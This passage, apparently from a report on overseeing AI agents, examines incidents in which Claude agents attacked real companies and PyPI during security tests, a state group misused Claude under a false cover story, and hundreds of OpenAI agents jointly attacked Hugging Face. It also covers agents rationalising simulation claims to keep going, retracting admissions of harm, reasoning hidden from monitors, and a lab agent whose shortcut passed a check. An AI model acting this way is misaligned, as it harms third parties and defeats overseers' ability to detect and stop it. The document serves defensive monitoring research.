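An intrusion can be legitimate even when the target is real. Companies hire security firms to attack their live systems and report the weaknesses. If the business had signed such a contract, the same actions could have been part of a service it had paid for. The transcript contained no contract, but the organisers of an exercise could have made an arrangement without mentioning it in the prompt. A monitor would have had to ask Irregular or the company to find out.

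Some of the evidence in the transcript was misleading. The agent found accounts in the company's system with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", where "ctf" is the usual abbreviation for capture the flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left these accounts during their own intrusions, but a reader could easily take them as a sign that the organisers had prepared the system for the exercise.

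The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption about permission. Its reasoning never described the environment as simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise. Only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party. It had tried to abandon the task when its target became unreachable, and it tried seven more times later, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the other three, partly for that reason.

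An operator can avoid some of this uncertainty by treating missing permission as a refusal. Under a rule such as "attack only the systems named in the task", attacking a system outside the list is a violation even if a company has a private agreement with the organisers, so a monitor doesn't need to know about the agreement. The rule would have covered all four incidents if someone had written an accurate list. It would also stop some legitimate work, such as a test that a client had approved by phone. It gives little protection when the person writing the list lies about what they are entitled to attack.

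### Other sessions and other people

Attackers exploited that weakness in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company's threat intelligence team discovered and stopped. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. The group had misled Claude by presenting the work as a cybersecurity firm's defensive testing.

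The false story was about permission, but the activity was also hard for a monitor to judge because the evidence was spread across sessions. In a single session, a customer might say they work for a security firm and ask for help testing one bank. A genuine firm would make the same request, and the monitor has only the customer's word that the bank has agreed. Thirty such sessions viewed together are more informative, because the monitor can see one customer working against banks, manufacturers and governments at the same time. A large security firm might have 30 such clients, so the pattern doesn't prove an attack, but it is a good reason to ask for the contracts.

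Small signs that are weak evidence in one session can quickly add up to strong evidence over many. Suppose 1% of customers who make such requests are attackers, and each session contains a slight oddity that is 1.5 times as likely with an attacker as with a genuine firm. The chance that the customer is an attacker is about 1.5% after one session, about 37% after ten, and above 99.9% after thirty.

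The calculation assumes that the oddities are independent, which is often wrong. A genuine firm with unusual working habits would produce the same oddity in all thirty sessions, so the later sessions would add almost no evidence. The monitor also has to link the sessions to the same actor. An attacker who opens thirty accounts, or spreads the work over several AI companies, leaves each monitor with a small part of the pattern.

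Agents can also act together without a person directing each of them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which people had at first attributed to one or two agents. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

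The harm from separate sessions can add up even if the sessions never communicate. The four Opus 4.7 runs each worked alone but attacked the same company. Someone assessing the damage from one transcript would have counted one intrusion, unless they recognised the traces of the others.

### Whether a careful reader could have known

One objection is that the agents left long transcripts, and a sensible person who read them would have realised that the targets were real. If so, inattention explains the incidents, and hidden context had little to do with them.

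The objection is largely right for Mythos 5. Early on, the agent remarked that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that if PyPI was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and not okay. It dropped the idea that PyPI was real, partly because it didn't recognise the security certificates, which were genuine, and partly because it thought the 2026 date must be staged. A human reader would at least have had reason to stop there and look up the package on PyPI's website.

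The agent's later actions were another warning. It spent much of the session trying to register an account, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic considers such steps unlikely to be part of a capture-the-flag exercise. In July the company had defended the agent's mistake by arguing that security tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one. That argument works for a single convincing website but is weaker when the supposed simulation includes many working email providers, payment companies and a full software repository.

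Anthropic also showed each of the run's tool results, without the surrounding transcript, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them likely to have come from real systems. This supports the objection, though someone reading the whole transcript would already have seen in the prompt that everything was simulated. The figure is also harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how often the copies mistook results from an actual simulation for real ones.

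The transcript of the internal research model would have helped a careful reader much less. After its practice machine shut down, the agent tested whether the internet it could reach was real. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of this evidence to indicate the real internet. The agent concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

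A reader who had correctly concluded that the agent was on the real internet would still not have known whose machines it was attacking. The agent mistook the neighbouring machines for targets that the organisers had set up for other competitors. Such targets could have been on the real internet, since organisers can rent ordinary cloud servers for an exercise. In Anthropic's timeline, the break-ins start at action 772 and the agent comes across a real company's name somewhere after action 1,100. It recognised the company at action 1,238, declared it out of scope and stopped the attack.

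Someone who had read as far as action 1,000 could therefore have found an intrusion but not identified a victim. To identify one, they would have needed the cloud provider's customer records or an answer from Irregular about which machines were part of the exercise. Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to tell from this transcript alone that the agent caused any harm, and one of Anthropic's monitors flagged none of the run's tool calls or results.

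The extent of the intrusion was also easy to get wrong. In its September assessment, Anthropic at first stated that the agent had penetrated several neighbouring systems. On 10 September it corrected this, stating that the agent had tried to enter several and had succeeded with one. The error may have been just a drafting slip, but the investigators had the full transcript and had known about the incident for nearly seven weeks.

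## Whether an agent's stated reasoning shows what it is doing

An agent's log can record a break-in without recording why the agent chose that machine. In the stated reasoning of Anthropic's internal research model, the reason given was that the machine appeared to be another competitor's target. A monitor who reads such text may learn some of the context missing from the log, if the text reliably reflects why the agent acted.

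### What reasoning can add

Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays £4,800 to an account that differs from the one in the ledger. Before paying, it might write that the invoice is newer than the ledger and probably right. It might write that the change looks suspicious but the user wants the job finished. Or it might not mention the account, because it never compared the invoice with the ledger. The tool call is the same in all three cases, but the reasoning can show whether the agent noticed the change, whether it had doubts and what it was trying to achieve.

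*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argued that when AI systems reason in human language, overseers have a unique opportunity to check that reasoning for signs of an intention to misbehave. It also warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

In tests on earlier models, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning was substantially more effective in almost every setting than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor.

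*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about why a model did something from questions about the steps it took. An agent that uses tools leaves a log of many of its steps, so its stated reasoning is most useful for learning why it took them. But these explanations are also the hardest to check, because the agent writes them itself and may leave out what determined its choice. An explanation may also be sincere but false, for example when a thief's email has tricked the agent into making a payment.

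### One monitor and three incidents

After the 2026 security tests that reached the internet, Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the transcripts from three of the four incidents. The monitor is an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, that reads transcripts after a run and passes anything suspicious to a second filter. Its main purpose is to catch catastrophic sabotage, but it should also catch unusually reckless actions.

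| Agent | What its reasoning said about the target | What the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was part of a simulation | About 1% of actions with the reasoning, about 50% without it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company that was part of the exercise | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | It was simulated, until the agent recognised a real company | The agent's own statement of the harm, but no tool calls or results |

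Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the attack as therefore permitted, so the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only user messages, tool calls and tool results, the share of actions flagged rose about fiftyfold. Removing the reasoning from the internal model's transcript would have reduced flagging, because the monitor reacted only after the agent had noticed the harm and written about it.

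The 50% figure for Mythos 5 doesn't measure how accurate the monitor is without the reasoning, because Anthropic doesn't report how often that setup flags exercises that went as planned. The agent's task was to hack something, so much of its log would look like an attack even in a sealed simulation. If the monitor also flags half the actions in exercises that went as planned, a company that runs thousands of exercises would get an alarm from nearly all of them.

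The automated check in Claude Code would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked unusually like a regular exercise, which the check has instructions not to block.

### Evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise

Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the run's tool results, seen in isolation, to be real. In its own reasoning, however, the agent clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

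The comparison is slightly unfair to the original agent, because the copies had to classify every result and the agent didn't. But leaving out the 27% raises the agent's figure only to about 1.5%. More importantly, the copies had not read the prompt, which told the agent that it had no internet access. An agent has some reason to trust its instructions, so it could reasonably need more evidence than the copies did to conclude that the internet was real. But it had more than a thousand actions to collect that evidence, and it never tested the question systematically.

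The internal research model did run tests, and its reasoning was less one-sided. It read 31% of the evidence from that period as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous, whereas separate copies judged 66% of it to be real. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake wasn't a fluke.

Many of the environments in which Claude models train are simulated, and Anthropic thinks this may bias the models towards concluding that a situation is simulated whenever they are uncertain.

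### Belief and stated belief

In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks largely to a false belief. Claude regularly called the internet a simulation, so the company wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards the simulation interpretation despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

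An agent's actions can also be evidence of what it believes. If it attacks a target because it believes the target is simulated, it should attack less often when it sees signs that the target is real.

The researchers tested this by cutting each transcript at a chosen point, editing what came just before, and letting the model continue from there many times. The table shows how often the model continued the conduct in question.

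| Agent | Edit | Replays in which it carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the malicious package | None | About 45% |
| | Signs that the network was real | About 45% |
| | A statement that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | None | 69% |
| | A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
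| | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal model, on recognising a real company | None | 94.5% |
| | Its reasoning starts by asserting that the situation is real | 0% |
| | Its reasoning starts by asserting that the internet is simulated | 100% |

Opus 4.7's stated reasoning was a fairly good guide to its behaviour. According to that reasoning, the company was real but part of the exercise, so evidence about permission should have changed the model's behaviour more than evidence that the company was real, and it did.

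Mythos 5's reasoning was a worse guide to its actions. Signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on just as often. In one replay it wrote that the site looked like the real index "or a very complete simulation" and that it was "proceeding regardless". Its view of the environment still had some effect, because an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from uploading the package by the planned route. In 22% of those replays, though, it looked for a simulated way to upload it. One interpretation is that the agent would stop only if it was nearly certain that the target was real, and found reasons not to be certain.

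Inserting a sentence at the start of the internal model's reasoning was enough to determine whether it stopped. A neutral sentence raised the share of replays in which it stopped from 5.5% to 14%, so part of the effect may come from inserting any text at all, but 14% is far below 100%. This shows that the reasoning affected what the agent did, but not that the reasoning was accurate, because an inserted sentence would have the same effect whether or not it was true.

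An agent may also carry on mainly because it has already started. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if three of its own turns came between the reminder and its next action. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it contributed to the biased reasoning.

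The text inserted in the replays can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and in the longer replays another Claude model made up the tool results. Each replay also starts from a transcript that may already contain harmful actions, and the model may just continue them. AI models graded most of the outputs, and people could not check every grade. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

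The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found a similar disconnect after a separate incident in its own tests, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but weaker results. The investigators recommend treating harmful conduct in a test as important evidence of a fault in the model, even if its reasoning describes the test as a simulation.

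### Questioning the agent

A monitor can use an agent's answers to questions as well as what it writes unprompted. *Monitoring monitorability* found that asking a model follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the reasoning behind its answers, makes monitoring more effective. The replays of the incidents suggest that the answers depend heavily on when and how someone asks.

The researchers paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this possibility up to 88% of the time. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the agent published the package, around action 1,400, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. It later rose to about 40% after the software condensed the earlier part of the transcript to save space.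 An investigator who asked only once could have reached very different conclusions about what the agent knew, depending on when they asked.

Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read (27% of the time, compared with 13% in answer to an ordinary question). When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or did less in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

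Opus 4.7 claimed to have authorisation in 75% of its first answers. When the researchers then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the agent conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. These follow-up questions hinted at the right answer, so the concession is weak evidence of what the agent had thought during the attack. But it does suggest that interrupting the run to ask them might have prevented some of the damage.

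Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity, which Anthropic did with a tool that translates it into short descriptions. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real, although the nearby text didn't suggest this. The agent might have had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool can also invent things, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

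None of this establishes that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Monitoring an agent often doesn't require knowing whether it is lying. If it attacks real systems regardless of what it writes about them, its operator has to stop it either way. The distinction matters more for fixing the agent, since better evidence might correct an honest mistake but wouldn't help if the agent looks for reasons to continue.

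### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Mythos 5 wrote a great deal, but if models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, monitors will have less to read. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

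*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes a test in which models had to solve maths problems without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra reportedly solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result among the models tested before it was an estimated 6 minutes. Skill at maths may not carry over to planning an intrusion that lasts for days. But many decisions that matter for monitoring, such as whether to ignore a changed account number, need far less thought, and an agent could make them without writing anything about them.

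The institute also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to, and at avoiding monitors that see only their actions.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing their reasoning down and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over written reasoning. The study calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

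OpenAI had been more optimistic in March, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI bases key evidence of GPT-6 Astra's alignment on reading the model's reasoning, even though that method is getting weaker.

Training can also accidentally make reasoning less informative. Suppose a developer means to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. A monitor that counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would wrongly report that the model was taking fewer.

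Such accidents don't always have a measurable effect. OpenAI investigated a similar mistake in its own training and concluded that it was unlikely to have affected the models' monitorability much. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence mostly convincing, and estimated that it removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that training that rewards the wrong outcomes can also make reasoning less informative, even without a penalty on the reasoning itself.

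When training has made a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor, further training may reverse the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its output. They tried it on three models with this problem, and monitoring improved in all three. The method doesn't reward the model for being right about the world, so reasoning can predict an action and still be false. For example, Mythos 5's statement that PyPI was simulated was consistent with the upload that followed, but it was false.

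### Which parts a monitor should read

Many companies can't see their agents' full reasoning, so a monitor sometimes has to work without it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies offer their customers, found that OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and that some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary may leave out the one sentence in which an agent noticed, for example, that an account number had changed.

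If the full text is available, an admission in it should usually count for more than a reassurance. Take the earlier example of 1,000 identical runs, 990 on a test network and ten on the live internet. Suppose the agent concludes that it is in a simulation in 95% of the test runs and, like the internal model in its replays, in 75% of the live ones:

| What the reasoning concludes | Test runs | Live runs | Chance that the run is live |
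|---|---|---|---|
| The network is simulated | 940.5 | 7.5 | 0.8% |
| The network is real | 49.5 | 2.5 | 4.8% |

The chance that the network is real starts at 1%. It rises nearly fivefold if the agent concludes in its reasoning that the network is real, and falls by only about a fifth if it concludes the opposite. If a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a stopped test, blocking the runs where the agent concludes the network is real and allowing the rest gives a loss of about 800. Blocking everything gives a loss of 990, so the reasoning has some value, but the router check in the earlier example cut the loss to about 20. The 95% figure is invented, and if the agent often mistook simulations for reality, its admissions would be less informative.

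This favours using two monitors to judge the log separately from the agent's reasoning. The first would read the user's messages, the tool calls and the results, and reach a verdict before seeing the agent's explanation. The second would read everything and could add a warning but not cancel one. On the three transcripts, the first would have flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions, and the second would have caught the internal model once it wrote about the harm. Two monitors also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag about 2%.

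For some rules, such as a list of the only systems an agent may contact, an investigator can tell from the actions alone whether the agent broke the rule. Reading the agent's explanation first doesn't help and could persuade the investigator of the wrong answer. The explanation becomes useful afterwards, when the investigator wants to know whether the agent misread the list or ignored it.

An agent's stated reasoning is most valuable when the log looks ordinary and the agent may know something the monitor doesn't. If the furniture maker's agent writes that the merchant's account number has changed, the payment software should hold the £4,800 so that somebody can ring the merchant and ask, even if the agent adds that the merchant has probably switched banks.

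## Evidence of effects from sources the agent does not control

A call to the timber merchant is useful because the agent neither makes the call nor writes the answer. The call is an example of independent evidence, which is evidence of an effect that reaches the monitor by a route the agent neither writes nor controls. An operator can add at least five kinds to a log:

| Method | What it observes | Who could falsify it | Main cost | What it misses |
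|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the changed system back through a separate login | What the system now holds | Anyone who can alter the system or the program that reads it | Arranging access to each system | Systems the operator can't query |
| Network records kept outside the agent's machine | Which computers the agent contacted, when, and how much data it sent | Whoever controls the network equipment | Storage, and staff to investigate alarms | The content of encrypted traffic, and whether the contact was allowed |
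| Signed receipts from the receiving service | What the service says it did | The service, or anyone who steals its key | The service has to build the system | Whether the right party signed |
| Asking the people affected | Effects on them, including ones no computer records | Those people, or an impostor | Staff time and delay | People who don't answer or haven't noticed |
| Reports from outsiders | Harm that the operator didn't expect | Anyone who files a false report | Sorting the reports | Harm that nobody notices or can trace to the agent |

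### Reading the system back

After the agent reports a payment, a separate program can log in to the bank, download the list of payments and compare it with the agent's log. The program's login should let it view payments but not make them. The agent should have no access to the login or the program, so that it can't choose which payments the program checks.

It also matters which system the program reads. The agent can't edit the bank's list of past payments, but it can edit the company's ledger, and reading a false entry back from the ledger won't show that it's false.

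Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggest that both the company that runs an agent and the providers of its tools keep logs. The company can see all the agent's requests, but a tool's provider may know more about what the tool did in response. Providers also have their own reasons to keep logs, such as preventing abuse. But each provider sees only the requests to its own service, so the furniture maker would have to combine records from its bank, email host and delivery firm. The timber merchant is unlikely to let a customer see its accounts.

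### Network records and Anthropic's August changes

A gateway is a computer that carries all traffic between the agent's machine and the outside world. It can record the destination, time and size of every connection. An agent with full control of its own machine can't edit that record unless it breaks into the gateway, and it can avoid being recorded only by finding a connection that bypasses the gateway.

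In the 2026 cybersecurity tests that reached the internet, a gateway's records would have shown traffic leaving a supposedly sealed exercise, regardless of what the agent wrote about simulations, but not whether the targets' owners had agreed. An agent could also send a customer list through an email service that the gateway allows, and encryption would hide the contents from the gateway.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defence in those tests, the configuration of the test environment. It has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a similar classifier in its riskier training environments,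 with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it.

Anthropic also asked outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access from the test environment by default, and to verify the block before every evaluation. It asked them to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout, and to end any run that goes outside its permitted scope. Anthropic's own computing clusters already blocked all outgoing traffic by default, but the July disclosures concerned tests on a partner's systems.

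Halting a run immediately is far better than finding the intrusion three months later. The amount of independent evidence a live monitor adds depends on the data it uses. If it infers internet access from tool calls and results, it still relies on the transcript, and a false description of the network that misled the agent may also mislead the monitor. Measuring network traffic directly avoids this problem.

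An alarm for unexpected internet access also doesn't help when the access is intentional. In the test where Mythos 5 tried to attack uninvolved people, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected it to the internet. To stop that run, a monitor would have needed information about which targets were off limits.

### Receipts and phone calls

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends that whenever a service does something important for an agent, it send a receipt directly to the person the agent acts for. Sending the receipt directly prevents the agent from withholding it, and the person can then challenge the action.

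A digital signature would also prevent the agent from altering the receipt. The timber merchant's payment portal could sign a statement with the invoice number, the amount, the receiving account and the time. The invoice number would keep anyone from passing off an old receipt as proof of a new payment.

But a thief can sign receipts too. If the furniture maker gets the supposed merchant's public key from the same email as the false bank details, the signature will verify even though the money went to the thief. The key has to come from earlier dealings with the merchant. A missing receipt is a warning only if the service reliably issues them.

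Calling people takes longer, but they may know things that no system records, such as whether the timber arrived. In the invented example of 1,000 invoice payments, 19 of them to thieves, a monitor with only the log makes at least 13 errors. Suppose an employee instead calls the supplier about each of the 100 payments whose bank details have changed, using a phone number from an old order. If the suppliers always answer correctly, the company stops 18 of the 19 payments to thieves and blocks no proper ones. The only remaining error is the payment to the thief whose bank details matched the ledger.

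At ten minutes each, the calls take about 17 hours. Calling suppliers about 100 randomly chosen payments would take as long and catch about two thieves, so the log is still useful for deciding whom to call. Email would be weaker than a call, because the thief may control the supplier's mailbox and the agent may have access to the furniture maker's.

### Reports from outsiders

All of these checks require the operator to decide what to look for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) proposes systems through which people and other agents can report harm. If agent A passes malicious instructions to agent B, the company that runs A won't see what B does with them, but those affected could report it. Reports could also reveal harm by agents that people run on their own computers, where no company monitors them.

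Attackers could flood a reporting system with false reports to distract investigators from real ones. Companies may also avoid looking for reports that could damage their reputation. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, to make them less reluctant, but think accountability will probably require some government action.

A victim also has to know whom to tell. PyPI quarantined Mythos 5's malicious package without knowing who had made it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) describes the same problem in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own evaluation, but the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI. Victims cannot see which account is behind the harm, and the model's provider, which can, does not see the harm itself.

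### Agent identifiers

One remedy is to make agents identify themselves. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The ID would contain a unique identifier and could link to other information, such as past incidents or the company that runs the system, which victims could contact to have it shut down. If an agent creates other agents, their IDs could point back to it.

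Encrypted connections guard against someone altering an ID on its way to the recipient, and digital signatures guard against someone forging an ID in another company's name. The scheme also has to stop people from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, so it has to tie each ID to the agent's actual output.

Few agents identified themselves reliably at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information about 30 leading agents. Seven published stable names and network addresses that websites could check, while six imitated an ordinary browser. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

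Signing has spread since then, mostly through a protocol called Web Bot Auth. An operator signs its agent's requests and publishes the verification key on its own web domain. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, adopted the protocol on 1 September 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to treat the signatures as a supplement to older checks. Meta's Muse agent began signing around 12 October, but few of its requests carried a signature by the end of the month, according to Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026).

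These signatures identify the service that sent a request, not a particular instance. Another recent addition, a scrambled user ID, is closer to the original proposal. It lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking everyone else, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026).

A valid signature may also cover only part of a request. Web Bot Auth requires the signature to cover the website's domain, but the signature covers the body of the request only if the agent adds a fingerprint of the body and signs that too. A payment request could therefore have a valid signature that doesn't protect the £4,800 or the account number. If someone steals a key, its owner can withdraw it from the published list, but each website will keep accepting the key until the site next updates its copy of the list.

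Chocron and colleagues propose tracing agents that don't identify themselves by planting a canary, a distinctive piece of content that the agent is likely to read. An authorised investigator might put an invented reference number such as RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message, then ask model providers to search a short period of their logs for it. This method worked nearly perfectly in tests where the operator wasn't trying to evade it. A malicious operator could filter out odd strings, so they also tried hiding the signal in things the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. Neither method can trace an agent whose owner runs the model privately.

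Reporting channels have developed less. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after their AI systems break out. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* for independent reporting that also covers agents and openly available models. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that existing programmes took reports only from people. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes a hotline that encourages agents to report one another.

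### When two checks share a source

Adding more checks helps much less if they miss the same cases. Suppose each of two checks misses 100 of 1,000 harmful payments. If their errors are independent, about 10 payments will get past both checks. If both checks rely on the same source, they may miss the same 100.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each check misses a share p of the harms, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

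share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10%, this is 1% when ρ is 0 and 10% when ρ is 1.

A program might compare each payment with the supplier ledger while an AI model compares the invoice with the same ledger. If a thief has already changed the ledger, both will approve the payment. Suppose each check misses 100 of 1,000 bad payments, the same 80 because the ledger was changed and another 20 for independent reasons. Together the checks still miss about 80 payments, or 8%, and a third check against the same ledger would hardly help.

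A phone call that misses 20% of thieves would be better to combine with either check, even though it is less accurate on its own. If its errors were independent of the ledger's, the two together would miss only 2%.

An operator can plant test cases to estimate how often two checks miss the same theft. If each check misses about 10% of thefts, then out of 100 planted thefts, both would miss about one if they fail independently and about ten if they always fail together. The estimate covers only the kinds of theft that somebody thought to plant.

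### Effects that evidence reaches too late

Some harm develops too slowly for any check to reveal it in time. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds, interviews and hires the people it expects to contribute most to a company over the long term. Any bias in its choices may become clear only years later, or when someone compares many companies that use such agents. Investigators might then need logs from long after the original agent stopped running.

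Other effects occur only in people. Chocron and colleagues describe an imaginary agent that a company tells to reduce cancellations. It finds that making customers feel guilty works, and it gradually starts harassing them. The company's records show delivered messages and fewer cancellations, so the agent would look successful to anyone who checked them. The customers feel the distress, but many of them won't complain.

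Evidence may also be on private systems that nobody is allowed to inspect. If an agent leaks the furniture maker's customer list to a competitor, the best evidence may be on the competitor's laptop, and getting a court order to inspect it could take months. Agents that run entirely on their owners' machines are harder still to investigate. Matias and Zhang point to a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that locally run models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No AI company would have logs of such a worm's reasoning.

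### Limiting what an agent can do

If evidence may come too late, the operator can limit the damage beforehand. The furniture maker could give its agent a payment login that works only for known suppliers and up to £5,000 a day. The token that PocketOS's agent found was intended for managing web addresses. If it had allowed nothing else, PocketOS would not have lost its database that way.

Making actions reversible gives the operator time to discover mistakes. Railway, for example, allows deletions to be undone for 48 hours. A holding period does the same for actions that are hard to reverse. The company might wait a day before paying into a new account, for instance. The hold has to last longer than the evidence takes to arrive. A one-day hold usually leaves enough time for a phone call, but it would end well before a merchant noticed the next month that an invoice was still unpaid.

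Loosemore recommends similar limits for services that receive an agent's requests, including spending caps, asking the customer to confirm again, and a way to undo the result. These measures work even when a service can't tell that an agent is present, such as when the agent acts through the customer's own logged-in browser.

Limits work best when something other than the agent enforces them. A bank can refuse a payment above a cap, whereas an agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt. A daily cap has to cover all of a company's agents together, so that they can't get around it by splitting a payment. Instructions are still worth writing carefully, and Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second version can be false.

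Undoing actions has its own problems, as Chan and colleagues explain in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Nobody can undo an injury caused by a robot. Merchants may resist sales that customers can easily reverse. Developers and users may supervise their agents less carefully if someone else pays for the mistakes. One suggestion is to make people pay insurance premiums or part of the cost when they use a rollback.

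### Checking afterwards, during and before

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how people in a computational biology laboratory tested AI agents on ordinary research tasks. It compares auditing an agent after a task, watching it during the task and steering it beforehand.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speeds, then average across the flies. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the agent's answer passed the test. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer, and an independent check of the result would have missed it.

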